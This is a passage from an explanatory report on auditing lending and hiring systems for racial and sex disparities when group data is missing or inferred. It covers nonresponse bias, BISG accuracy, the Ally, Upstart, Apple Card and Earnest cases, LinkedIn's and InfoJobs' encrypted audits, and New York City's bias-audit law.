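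People's choices differed from their stated priorities. When asked to rank the factors directly, they put the method of protecting privacy first and payment last. When they chose between options, payment mattered most, accounting for 23.6% of the variation in appeal, followed by who stored the data (20.3%), what the audit aimed to achieve (19.2%), and the method of protection (15.1%). These percentages depend on the options offered, so payment would probably have mattered less if the largest payment had been $1 instead of $5.

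The ratings below are averages on a scale from 0 (least acceptable) to 100 (most acceptable). They don't measure the share of people who would take part.

| Feature | Option | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Research centre | 76.9 |
| | Non-profit organisation | 72.8 |
| | Commercial company | 56.7 |
| Who runs the audit | Auditing agency or regulator | 73.6 |
| | Developer of the hiring system | 63.5 |
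| Protection | Anonymisation and encryption | 76.2 |
| | The same, with data split between parties | 86.5 |
| Data collected | Demographic data only | 66.7 |
| | Demographic data, hiring decisions and qualifications | 75.3 |
| Payment | None | 40.3 |
| | $5 gift card | 79.9 |

Participants' preference for research centres over companies suggests that a paid commercial auditor would get fewer answers than a university running the same protocol. Participants also preferred an audit that would help improve the hiring system to one that would only evaluate it, and were willing to give it more data. The researchers suggest that people share more when they can see what their data will achieve, which is plausible, but the survey did not test this separately.

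Participants who were not White rated basic anonymisation and encryption at 80.2, compared with 73.6 among White participants. This is encouraging for audits, which often have too few people from minorities. But nobody in the survey handed over data for an audit. The participants were paid members of an online survey panel, and nearly three-quarters had a university education. Ordinary applicants may be less willing to share data and less interested in how an audit works. The results are therefore better evidence for choosing between designs than for predicting response rates.

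Payment also creates a legal problem in Europe, where consent must be freely given. A large payment could pressure an unemployed applicant, so the researchers recommend moderate amounts. In their work with InfoJobs, He and colleagues also try to avoid pressure by having an independent third party ask for the data only after candidates know the result, so candidates need not fear that refusing will lose them the job. But the result can then influence who answers.

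### When rejected applicants stay silent

In the earlier example, a lender approved 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 700 of 1,000 in group B. Suppose that group A is a minority and that a third party asks all the applicants about their race after the decisions. In group A, 60% of approved applicants answer, but only 30% of rejected applicants do. In group B, 60% answer whether they were approved or rejected.

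| | Approved and answered | Rejected and answered | Measured approval rate | True approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 of 500 | 150 of 500 | 66.7% | 50% |
| Group B | 420 of 700 | 180 of 300 | 70% | 70% |

The measured gap is 3.3 points instead of 20, and the impact ratio is 0.95 instead of 0.71, even though more than half of the applicants answered and all of them told the truth.

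The error follows a simple rule. If odds are the number of approvals per rejection, then

measured odds = true odds × (response rate of approved applicants / response rate of rejected applicants).

Group A's true odds of approval are 1, but approved applicants are twice as likely to answer as rejected applicants, so the measured odds are 2, or two approvals for every rejection. If this ratio of response rates were the same in both groups, the measured approval rates would still be wrong, but the odds ratio between the groups would be correct.

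Selective nonresponse can also exaggerate a disparity. Rejected minority applicants who suspect discrimination may be especially keen to answer. If 60% of rejected minority applicants answered but only 30% of approved ones did, group A's measured approval rate would be 33% and the gap would be 37 points.

### Weighting the answers

The lender knows every decision, so an auditor can see that 60% of approved applicants responded but only 41.25% of rejected ones. Weighting corrects for this by counting each approved respondent as 1/0.60 = 1.67 people and each rejected respondent as 1/0.4125 = 2.42. The weighted estimate is right if the decision is the only thing that affects whether people respond.

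In this example, weighting raises the measured gap only from 3.3 to 3.7 points. Weighting assumes that the rejected applicants who did not answer have the same racial make-up as those who did, but most of these nonrespondents belong to group A.

More detailed weights help. Suppose that group A's applicants live mainly in Riverside and group B's mainly in Hillside, split 80 to 20 as in the earlier example. The response rate among approved applicants is 60% in both places, but among rejected applicants it is 34% in Riverside and 51% in Hillside. From that difference, the auditor can suspect that minority applicants may be staying silent after a rejection. Weighting by both decision and neighbourhood raises the measured gap to 9.6 points, still less than half the true figure. Weighting fails if nobody in some category answers, because no responses can be weighted to represent the missing people.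 If only a few answer, each counts for so many others that the estimate becomes unstable.

### Sensitivity bounds

An auditor can instead calculate how much the result would change under different assumptions about the people who did not answer. With no assumptions, each of the 950 applicants who did not answer could belong to either group, so group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 51 percentage points below group B's to 45 points above it. At a response rate of around 6%, the share of US members who have told LinkedIn their race or ethnicity, the range would cover almost every possible result.

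The auditor can get a more useful range by assuming a limit on how much nonresponse depends on the decision. Suppose the auditor believes that the decision did not affect who answered in group B, and that approved applicants in group A were between one and two times as likely to answer as rejected ones. The formula for odds then gives a gap of between 3.3 and 20 points. The auditor can also report the tipping point at which the impact ratio falls below 0.8. Here, that happens once approved applicants in group A are about 1.6 times as likely to answer as rejected ones.

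These bounds are reliable only if the assumed range is correct, which the existing answers cannot confirm. If the true response ratio in group A were three, the gap would be 30 points, outside the bounds. The best check is to choose at random some of the applicants who did not respond and try harder to reach them, for example by phone or with a payment. If most of them respond this time, their answers show whether nonrespondents differ from the rest.

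### A small truthful sample or a complete inferred one?

Voluntary answers are usually more accurate than guesses based on names and addresses, but inference covers nearly everyone. Suppose a random sample of 200 of the lender's 2,000 applicants answer, 100 from each group. The 95% margin of error for the gap is about 13 points. In the earlier two-neighbourhood example, the weighted estimator based on inferred race was also off by about 13 points. With 800 answers, the sampling margin would fall to about 7 points, but more applicants would not reduce the error from inferring race. A larger sample also does not reduce the bias that arises when some kinds of people are less likely to answer, so people's reasons for answering matter more than the number of answers.

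An auditor can combine the two sources so that each supplies what it measures best. The formula that Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues use needs a group's share of approvals and its share of applicants. Among the approved applicants who answered, 300 of 720, or 41.7%, belong to group A. If inference from names and addresses correctly puts group A at half of all applicants, its approval rate is

0.417 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 50%,

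which is the true rate. The silence of rejected applicants does no harm, because the calculation never uses their answers.

This works only if approved applicants in both groups are equally likely to answer and the inferred share is accurate. If inference put group A at 45% of applicants instead of the true 50%, the estimated approval rates would be 55.6% and 63.6%, and the estimated gap would be 8 points instead of 20. To avoid relying on the inferred share, an auditor could have a third party ask for race when people apply, which is when American mortgage lenders ask. The decision could not affect who answers because it would not have been made yet, but applicants might worry that their answers, or a refusal, would affect their chances of approval.

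## What have audits of lenders found, and how well did the methods work?

American mortgage lenders ask applicants for their race, so their files are the best place to test methods that infer it. An auditor can infer race from names and addresses, then compare the resulting disparity with the one calculated from reported race. Lenders that make car, personal and private student loans usually do not have reported race, so auditors of those loans use methods tested on mortgages and cannot check the results.

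According to the CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), 12% of American adults in 2010 were Black, but only 6% of mortgage applicants were. BISG uses census tables that describe the whole population, so it overestimates the number of Black mortgage applicants. Car loan borrowers differ from mortgage borrowers, so the error for car loans could be larger, smaller or in the other direction.

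Public mortgage records omit names and credit scores, so even a mortgage test needs a lender's cooperation. Because of these gaps, Chen and colleagues had to infer race from the census tract alone, and Fisher and colleagues had to make up surnames. The CFPB and its main critics both had private files with real names. Their dispute began with car loans.

### The Ally settlement

Most Americans who finance a car at a dealership get an indirect loan. The dealer sends the application to one or more lenders, and each interested lender quotes a rate based on the borrower's credit risk. The dealer can charge the customer a higher rate and earn money from the difference. Lenders commonly capped this markup at 2 or 2.5 percentage points. The lender sets the markup policy but never meets the customer, and neither company records the customer's race.

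In December 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department announced that Ally, a large car lender, would pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties over its markup policy. They alleged that the policy had harmed more than 235,000 minority borrowers, so the damages averaged about $340 per borrower. In its complaint, the government alleged that the extra markup was 0.29 percentage points for Black borrowers, 0.20 for Hispanic borrowers and 0.22 for Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers. Ally also had to check its whole portfolio for pricing disparities at dealerships, according to American Banker's *Firms Charged with Discriminatory Auto Loan Pricing Paying Back $80M*.

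All of these figures depend on BISG. Baines and Courchane (2014), in *Fair Lending*, describe how the CFPB used it. The bureau estimated each borrower's probability of belonging to each group and ran a regression of the markup on those probabilities. It then calculated the total harm by applying the resulting gap to every contract, weighted by the borrower's probability. Finally, it had to identify people to pay. Baines and Courchane worked for the consultancy Charles River Associates and wrote the study for the American Financial Services Association (AFSA), a lenders' trade group.

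The CFPB published its BISG code and a test of its accuracy in September 2014, nine months after the settlement. The law firm Orrick (2014) pointed out that the bureau did not explain which borrowers it treated as comparable or how large a gap it considered unlawful. Outsiders could therefore check the inferred race but not the disparity.

### Two tests of BISG

The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. Two months after the bureau published its results, Baines and Courchane ran a similar test on another set of mortgage applications. The table shows the figures for Black applicants, some of them calculated from the CFPB's published counts.

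| | CFPB | Baines and Courchane |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 190,435 | about 292,000 |
| Reported Black share | 6.2% | 7.8% |
| Black share according to BISG | 7.5% | 11.0% |
| Overcount of Black applicants | 20% | 41% |
| Share of Black applicants found, 80% cutoff | 39% | 24% |
| Share of those labelled Black who were not, 80% cutoff | 11% | 22% |
| Share of Black applicants found, 50% cutoff | 60% | 48% |
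| Share of those labelled Black who were not, 50% cutoff | 27% | 44% |

The two tests' results were closer for Hispanic applicants. With an 80% cutoff, BISG identified 65% of them in the CFPB's test and 59% in the other. In both tests, about 13% of the people it labelled Hispanic were not Hispanic.

The choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look trivial or serious. Using the 80% cutoff, the CFPB wrongly labelled 1,084 people as Hispanic. They made up 0.6% of all non-Hispanic applicants (the false positive rate) and 13% of everyone labelled Hispanic (the false discovery rate). Baines and Courchane report false discovery rates but call them "false positives". The false discovery rate is more useful for an audit because it shows how mixed the labelled group is, but readers cannot compare it with the CFPB's 0.6%.

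BISG did better in the CFPB's test than in Baines and Courchane's, perhaps because the methods differed. Baines and Courchane used census tracts, while the CFPB used smaller block groups wherever it could locate the exact address. The CFPB also dropped 12% of its original sample, almost entirely because the surname was missing from the census list, and this removed some of the hardest cases. Baines and Courchane suggest that part of the reason is that the bureau's applicants were less diverse. That is doubtful, because a label is more likely to be right when the group is more common, other things being equal, so their own sample should have had the lower false discovery rate.

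Both tests agree that BISG counts too many Black mortgage applicants. The CFPB's counts show where the excess comes from.

| BISG probability of being Black | Applicants | Average probability | Share who reported being Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 160,733 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 10–20% | 9,742 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 50–60% | 1,680 | 54.9% | 43.8% |
| 90–100% | 3,693 | 96.1% | 92.3% |
| All applicants | 190,435 | 7.5% | 6.2% |

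BISG ranks people well, since the reported share rises steadily with the probability, but the probabilities are too high. An auditor who knows the racial make-up of the applicants can scale the probabilities down, but a car lender doesn't know that make-up.

The car dealers' association NADA later cited the 41% overcount as a flaw in the CFPB's car-loan method. That figure comes from mortgage data, and nobody has a comparable one for Ally's borrowers.

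### Did BISG exaggerate the price gap?

Miscounting borrowers does not necessarily make the estimated price gap wrong, so Baines and Courchane ran the CFPB's type of regression on mortgages that lenders had granted. They ran it once with reported race and once with BISG probabilities. The table shows how much each group's annual percentage rate differed from that of White borrowers, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

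| Group | Reported race | BISG probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.1 | 26.4 |
| Hispanic | 19.0 | 29.7 |
| Asian | −5.2 | −7.3 |

BISG made the gap for Black borrowers look nearly twice as large as it was. It also counted 19,072 Black borrowers among these loans, when only 12,022 people had reported being Black. Damages calculated by multiplying the number of borrowers by the gap would have been about three times the correct amount.

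The regression overstated the gap because it attributed differences between neighbourhoods to race. In tracts that were less than 10% Black, BISG with an 80% cutoff missed 98% of Black applicants, and it generally missed more of them as incomes and credit scores rose. Borrowers with high probabilities of being Black therefore tended to have weaker credit than other Black borrowers. Weaker credit raises mortgage rates for borrowers of any race, but the regression counted that increase as an effect of race.

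This is good evidence that the method is biased, since the two regressions used the same loans. It is weaker evidence of how large the bias was in the Ally case. The mortgage test compared full interest rates, which depend heavily on credit scores, while the Ally case concerned a markup that dealers added after the lender had priced the risk. But Baines and Courchane found that markups also rise as credit worsens, so the method probably exaggerated the disparity in the Ally case somewhat.

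They also analysed a database of 8.2 million car contracts from 2012 and 2013. About 30% had manufacturer-subsidised rates, on which dealers generally cannot charge a markup, so the researchers excluded these from the markup comparison. The table gives the extra markup compared with White borrowers, in basis points, with race inferred by BISG.

| What the comparison holds constant | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
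|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 9.4 | 13.4 |
| Credit tier | 5.4 | 1.8 | 14.0 |
| Metropolitan area | 19.8 | 13.1 | 9.9 |
| Credit tier and metropolitan area | 7.8 | 5.6 | 10.1 |

After also accounting for loan length and whether the car was new, gaps of 6 to 9 basis points remained, or less than $1 a month. Most of the reduction for Black and Hispanic borrowers came from accounting for credit tier. Comparing borrowers within the same metropolitan area widened the gaps for both groups.

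It is disputable whether an audit should hold credit tier constant, because the lender's own rate already covers the risk. Baines and Courchane argue that people with good credit are more likely to have a competing offer, and that they often repay early, which can cost the dealer the markup. The counterargument is that letting dealers charge more to people with weak credit, for reasons other than risk, may itself cause the disparate impact. If so, holding credit constant removes the effect the audit set out to measure. Better data on race would not settle the dispute, because the answer depends on which business reasons the law accepts.

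Inferred race explained less than 1% of the variation in markups. Baines and Courchane also consider this worrying, but a real average gap of 17 basis points would explain very little of the variation when individual markups range from zero to 250 basis points.

### Finding the people to pay

BISG totals may be useful for measuring a disparity, but the method cannot identify with much confidence which borrowers should receive damages. It implied that about 1,005,000 of the borrowers in the 8.2 million car contracts were Black. Nearly 93,000 of these came from adding up small probabilities across almost six million contracts, each with less than a 10% chance of belonging to a Black borrower.

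Baines and Courchane recommended leaving people with probabilities below 50% out of any calculation of harm. In the CFPB's mortgage data, that rule would have excluded 40% of Black applicants. They also proposed that recipients confirm their race before getting money, which deals with the problem better because it replaces the estimate with the recipient's own answer. The CFPB reported in *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages* that the settlement administrator mailed cheques to harmed borrowers who took part.

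### What Congress repealed

In March 2013, before the Ally settlement, the CFPB warned lenders in a bulletin that their markup policies could violate ECOA. Congress passed a resolution disapproving the bulletin, and the President signed it on May 21, 2018. The resolution cancelled the bulletin but did not amend ECOA, undo the settlement or prohibit the use of BISG. The CFPB's *Ally Financial Inc. and Ally Bank* page now carries a notice about the bureau's 2026 rule, under which ECOA does not cover disparate impact.

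A later study by the economist Lanning used BISG and found racial disparities in indirect car loans. AFSA's *Disparities in Indirect Auto Loans* (2023) objected that BISG can be flawed, citing the Charles River research. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to studies that use BISG and find little or no disparity.

### Which estimator suits loan prices?

Zhang (2018), in *Assessing Fair Lending Risks Using Race/Ethnicity Proxies*, used mortgage data to compare ways of estimating price gaps between groups from the probabilities of each borrower's race or ethnicity. Zhang proposed assigning each borrower to the most probable group, so a borrower with a 45% chance of being Black, 40% of being White and 15% of being Hispanic would count as Black. A threshold estimator with a 50% cutoff would drop this borrower, and the CFPB's regression would use the 0.45 probability. Zhang concluded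 that assigning borrowers to their most probable group gave more accurate mortgage price gaps than existing practice.

That advantage may not carry over to other loans. Fisher and colleagues point out that any method that assigns people to groups gives correct results only if the people assigned to a group have the same average outcome as its real members. This may be roughly true for mortgage prices at some lenders but false for approvals at a car lender.

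They also describe a 2021 simulation by Pace that tested a regression like the CFPB's on an invented loan fee. The regression measured the gap correctly when the fee depended directly on race, but its estimate was materially wrong when the fee depended on the neighbourhood's median income. Such a regression therefore works better for direct discrimination, which remains unlawful under the CFPB's new rule, than for the disparate impact that auditors of AI models usually look for.

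### Small-business loans and the opposite error

Greenwald and co-authors found an error in the other direction, an underestimate. They studied applications for small-business loans made through Lendio, an online marketplace, between 2017 and 2019, and inferred race from photographs of the applicants as well as from names and addresses. The weighted estimator with BISG gave a gap in approval rates of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points when race was inferred from images. They report an underestimate of 43%, although the rounded figures give 39%.

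The images are an imperfect benchmark because they also give only an estimate of the applicant's race. But the same research also found large errors when comparing BISG predictions with small-business borrowers' self-reported race. BISG was most likely to misclassify Black borrowers in richer and Whiter areas, the same pattern Baines and Courchane found in mortgages.

BISG overstated a gap by 87% in one study and understated one by about two-fifths in the other. These results are compatible because the first study used the regression and the second used the weighted estimator, which tend to err in opposite directions. An auditor can calculate both estimates from the same file. Under the conditions that Elzayn and colleagues set out, the true gap lies between them, so if the auditor publishes only one, the lender or its critics may dispute the choice.

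Misclassification can also distort how lenders respond to a disparity. If a regulator judges a bank by BISG probabilities, approving a Black applicant with a 90% probability of being Black adds 0.9 of an approval to the Black total, while approving one with a 20% probability adds only 0.2. The bank can therefore improve its figures most easily in heavily Black neighbourhoods, and treating Black applicants fairly elsewhere improves them little. Greenwald and co-authors estimate that regulation based on self-reported race would increase lending to Black borrowers and shift some lending towards richer areas.

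### Upstart's independent monitor

Upstart runs an AI model that banks use to approve and price personal loans. It considers education and employment as well as credit history. In 2019 the CFPB reported on a test in which the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, with average interest rates 16% lower. The results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that required further analysis under Upstart's compliance plan.

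The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, tested the model differently in 2020, by requesting quotes for hypothetical borrowers who were identical except for their college. A graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid almost $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. This kind of test needs no data on anyone's race. It shows that the college affected the model's quotes, but not how large the disparity was among real applicants.

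Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund then agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It examined Upstart's model and applicant data, inferring race because Upstart does not ask for it. It found that the model approved Black applicants less often than White applicants, by a statistically and practically significant margin. It found no practically significant disparities in the price of approved loans.

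The monitor next searched for a less discriminatory alternative, a model that predicts repayment about as well but has a smaller disparity. Software trains many versions of the model, and the auditor compares their accuracy and approval gaps. When race is inferred, this comparison can understate how much a new model reduces the disparity. In the two-neighbourhood example, where approval depended only on group, the weighted estimator estimated a true gap of 20 points as 7.2 points. If a new model halved the true gap to 10 points, the estimate would fall to 3.6. The improvement would appear to be 3.6 points instead of 10, which would make any loss of accuracy seem harder to justify.

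The monitorship ended without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should give up. The monitor held that an alternative model performs comparably if its accuracy falls within the margin of uncertainty around the current model's accuracy. Upstart disagreed. Suppose the current model scores 0.750 on some measure of accuracy, with a margin of 0.006 either way, and the alternative scores 0.747. The monitor would consider the difference too small to matter. Upstart could reply that 0.747 is still the best estimate, and that a small loss of accuracy costs a significant amount of money across many loans.

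In Upstart's favour, both models score the same applicants, so much of the random error affects them equally, and a direct comparison can detect a difference much smaller than either model's own margin of error. But a detectable difference may still be unimportant. If a lender regularly accepts accuracy changes of 0.003 when it retrains its model, it has a weak case for rejecting a fairer model over a loss of that size.

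### The Apple Card inquiry

In November 2019 a software entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the card. The department reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, but it criticised the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

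Goldman could not ask applicants their sex, so anyone comparing men and women had to infer it. Inferring sex from first names, as the CFPB does, is much more reliable than inferring race with BISG. If the method mislabelled 3% of each sex regardless of the lending decision, the measured gap would still be 94% of the true one. Errors in inferring sex were therefore unlikely to have hidden a large disparity.

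The choice of comparison mattered more. The department asked whether men and women with similar credit records got similar results. But spouses who share their money can have very different records if, for example, only one of them is responsible for the mortgage and the older credit cards. A comparison of people with similar credit histories can clear the bank's model without showing whether relying on credit history puts women at a disadvantage.

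### What Earnest has to test

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting for disparate impact. One of the model's inputs was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on federal loans. The state alleged that using this rate led to lower approval rates and worse terms for Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status.

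The settlement requires written policies for Earnest's models, regular tests for disparate impact, and more tests after events such as a model change. Earnest must also look for less discriminatory alternatives and report to the attorney general. The settlement goes further than the Ally settlement, which dealt mainly with prices set by dealers, because it covers how the lender builds and changes its own model.

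An auditor can examine an input like the cohort default rate without inferring any borrower's race, because the federal government publishes each college's default rate and racial make-up. If colleges with high default rates enrol more Black students, using the rate could cause a disparity. Measuring how much the rate changes Earnest's decisions still requires data on applicants, and student lenders face the same limits as car lenders on asking about race.

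### Has any lender used encryption or differential privacy?

No published audit of a lender's decisions appears to have used secure computation or differential privacy in production. In 2019, Chen and colleagues wrote that auditors had to infer race partly because secure protocols were lacking. The prototypes described earlier used credit data for experiments, and Meta adds noise when it measures who sees credit ads, but neither is an audit of who gets a loan.

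Lenders have had little practical reason to adopt these methods. Secure computation is most useful when a separate organisation holds records of people's true race, and for most American loans no such organisation exists. A compliance team can run BISG on the lender's own files without involving anyone else, and a regulator can demand those files. The CFPB protects borrowers in public mortgage data with older methods, such as rounding loan amounts, grouping ages and withholding credit scores. But without credit scores, outsiders cannot tell how much of a disparity in approvals reflects differences in credit.

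### What has changed since the federal retreat?

Lenders have disclosed little about their own testing since the CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026, so most of the evidence comes from companies that sell testing. SolasAI, one of the two consultancies that joined the National Fair Housing Alliance's suit over lost work, alleges that some firms paused contract talks before the rule was final and that it had to delay raising capital. The consultancies' claims, made before the rule took effect, are evidence that some lenders acted early. They don't establish how many lenders stopped testing altogether, since a lender can drop a consultant and continue testing in-house.

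Lenders also disagree about what they want. The Innovation Council, whose members include Upstart, Block and Chime, told the CFPB that disparate impact liability provides a "pro-innovation framework for preventing discrimination". The complaint also cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as signs of concern that the bureau might treat a lender's voluntary effort to reduce a disparity as intentional discrimination. A lender with that concern has a reason not to measure disparities at all, even if state law still makes it liable for those it would have found.

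## What have audits of hiring systems found, and how well did the methods work?

American employers may ask job applicants about race and sex, so hiring audits depend less than lending audits on guesses from names and addresses. The main weakness of hiring audits is that many applicants leave these questions blank. Encrypted audits have also advanced furthest in hiring. LinkedIn runs them in production, and the Spanish job platform InfoJobs has tried one on six months of applications.

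### How LinkedIn runs a test

LinkedIn's engineers first tried to use only the voluntary survey on race and ethnicity, which about 6% of US members have answered. They corrected for differences between respondents and other members. The corrected estimates gave the right direction for the disparities, but Osoba and colleagues found their size hard to calibrate, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. The engineers therefore used BISG for members who hadn't answered the survey and kept the survey as a second source.

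In a test, the responsible AI team prepares the data on race, and the product team holds the member IDs, the model's scores and the outcomes.

1. The responsible AI team randomly changes some survey answers, calculates BISG probabilities from surnames and ZIP codes, and combines the two sources.
2. It lowers the most confident probabilities by a small random amount, a step called clipping.
3. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities with separate keys, sends them to the product team and deletes the original table.
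4. The teams match their records by double encryption, as described earlier, which gives the responsible AI team a joined table without IDs.
5. The responsible AI team decrypts the probabilities, weights the product team's encrypted outcomes by them and adds up the totals for each group.
6. The product team decrypts the totals and divides them to get each group's average.

In the first step, LinkedIn uses randomised response with ε = 4.5, which changes 5.26% of survey answers. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak protection by itself and rely mainly on encryption and deletion. Even at this rate, false answers can outnumber true ones for a small group. Suppose 10,000 members answered, including 100 American Indians. About 95 of those 100 answers would stay the same, but about 104 answers from other members would change to American Indian. An analyst can correct for this because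 the error rates are known. The effect on LinkedIn's results is probably small, since most members have no survey answer to change.

LinkedIn clips probabilities above 0.825, which hides who answered the survey. Without clipping, a survey answer would appear as a probability of exactly 1, which BISG rarely produces. For 90% of members, the highest BISG probability is below 0.825.

The engineers also compared several versions of BISG with the survey answers. Adding first names made no meaningful difference, although it had helped in the mortgage test described earlier. Dropping location slightly improved the overall fit but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. LinkedIn therefore uses surname and ZIP code, with tables from the 2010 census. The comparison covers only members who chose to answer the survey, so the results may not hold for others.

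Testing and debugging were harder than the cryptographic design. They took at least ten times as much effort as for a comparable system run by one team, because many faults appeared only when the two teams' programs exchanged data.

### What LinkedIn measured

LinkedIn has published test results for two AI systems, one that ranks members and one that recommends items, apparently jobs, to them. Neither test compared selection rates.

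For the first system, LinkedIn compared people in neighbouring positions in the ranking. If the model ranks people by relevance alone, the higher-ranked person should on average be at least as relevant as the person just below, whatever their groups. Suppose that in pairs where a White member ranks just above a Black member, the White members' average relevance is 0.40 and the Black members' is 0.46. The difference of −0.06 would suggest that the model ranks White members too high. LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group and compared them with everyone else, because separate groups would have left too few neighbouring pairs. It found no statistically significant negative difference in the top six positions.

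For the second system, LinkedIn checked whether members of all six racial and ethnic groups received equally good recommendations, using a measure that is highest when the most relevant items come first. The groups' 96% confidence intervals overlapped, so LinkedIn classified the bias as low.

Oddly, every group's average was less than 80% of the average for the full test data. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because they had to leave out members outside the United States and residents of some states with their own privacy laws. The comparison between groups may still be sound, but it describes an unusual subset of users.

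### Could the tests have missed a disparity?

LinkedIn uses the weighted estimator, which tends to understate gaps when many people's group is uncertain. In the earlier two-neighbourhood example, only 68% of the weight counted towards the minority came from minority applicants. The ranking test makes this worse because it multiplies the probabilities of two people. If both estimates were as uncertain as in that example, only 46% (0.68 × 0.68) of the weight for a given type of pair would come from pairs of that type. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that such uncertainty pulls measured disparities towards zero.

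The confidence intervals do not account for errors in the BISG probabilities, because LinkedIn's bootstrap keeps each member's probabilities the same in every random sample. If those probabilities are wrong, the intervals can be narrow and still miss the true value.

Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that two groups are equal. Suppose two groups average 0.50 and 0.53, each with a standard error of 0.01. Their 95% intervals run from 0.48 to 0.52 and from 0.51 to 0.55, so they overlap. But if the estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is

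√(0.01² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.014,

and a gap of 0.03 is more than twice that, which is statistically significant. LinkedIn has some reason to be strict, since six groups make 15 pairs, and the more pairs it tests, the likelier it is that at least one will differ by chance. Still, it could test each gap directly without any more encrypted computation. The product team already receives every group's average for about 1,000 random samples and could subtract one from another in each.

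LinkedIn did not publish the groups' averages or the width of the intervals for either system, so outsiders cannot tell how large a disparity the tests would have caught. The check on artificial data was accurate to within 0.0003, but it used random race probabilities unrelated to the outcomes, so it tested only the encrypted arithmetic. Testing whether the system detects disparities would require artificial members with known groups, a built-in disparity and realistic BISG errors.

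The ranking test also depends on how LinkedIn measures relevance. If it uses recruiters' responses, and recruiters respond more often to White members with the same qualifications, a model that ranks White members higher will look accurate.

LinkedIn also estimated the share of members in senior roles. It compared the result with a separate analysis of survey respondents, and the comparison is somewhat reassuring.

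| Share in senior roles | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted system, random sample of US members | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.4 points |
| Survey respondents only | 34.6% | 33.4% | 1.2 points |

The gaps are similar, so the system had not removed this disparity. But survey respondents are much more likely than other members to hold senior jobs, so the gaps describe two different populations and could match by coincidence.

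Both teams belong to LinkedIn and exchange encrypted files through a file system the company controls, so outsiders cannot independently check the results.

### The InfoJobs trial

InfoJobs has more than 10 million candidates. In the protocol that He and colleagues designed with the company, an independent third party asks candidates about their sensitive attributes, splits each answer into two secret shares, and sends one share to the employer.

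The third party also creates shares for people who refused to answer, so that the employer can't tell who they are. It records a refusal as −1, which stands for no group, and splits it like any other answer. In the arithmetic modulo 101 used earlier, −1 is the same as 100, so the third party might keep 29 and send the employer 71, since 29 + 71 = 100. To the employer, 71 looks just like a share of a real answer. The two parties then check which values match each group's code, without revealing the values. Because −1 never matches, refusals are left out of the results.

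InfoJobs tried the computation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, covering January to June 2024. The process took about 46 minutes on a cluster of up to 12 machines. A data scientist worked on the project for about five months, with help from colleagues, and spent most of that time connecting data sources and designing a dashboard.

However, InfoJobs simulated the third party, so its own systems produced and stored both sets of shares. It also used only age and gender, which some candidates had already given the platform and which are not special categories under the GDPR. The trial shows that secure computation can handle a large platform's data, but not that it keeps attributes from the company, because the company already had them. The computation might also take longer with two separate organisations, since they would have to exchange messages over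 a network.

No outside organisation asked candidates about their ethnicity either, so the trial doesn't show how many would answer. If 6% did, as at LinkedIn, an auditor would know the ethnicity of about 13 of the 211 applicants for an average job, too few for a useful comparison. The auditor would have to combine data from many jobs, which can hide disparities in individual ones.

He and colleagues report little of what the dashboard revealed about hiring. In one example, women make up 39.4% of the candidates for a job, which is below the 43.3% across the platform but above the 35.1% for similar job titles, so whether they look underrepresented depends on the comparison. The company found it hard to set a threshold for automatic warnings, partly because European discrimination law has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

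### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test of government-mandated hiring audits. The city enacted the law in December 2021, and its rule took effect on July 5, 2023, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must complete a "bias audit" within the year before they use the tool, and must notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require companies to conduct and publish such audits of commercial products.

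*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the required calculations. If the tool selects people, the auditor reports each group's selection rate and impact ratio. If it scores them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but the auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio.

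The median can be a misleading cutoff. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each score above the median. The published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, 50 from one group and 150 from the other, the selection rates are 5% and 15%, and the true ratio is 0.33.

Auditors must also report how many people they left out of the ratios because their race or sex was unknown. The rule does not call for estimating these people's groups.

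### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for these audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, published in 44 reports.

| Finding | Share of audits |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| At least one impact ratio above 1, which the law's definition rules out | 54% |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% |
| Job or position not identifiable | 62% |
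| Date the employer first used the tool not identifiable | 86% |

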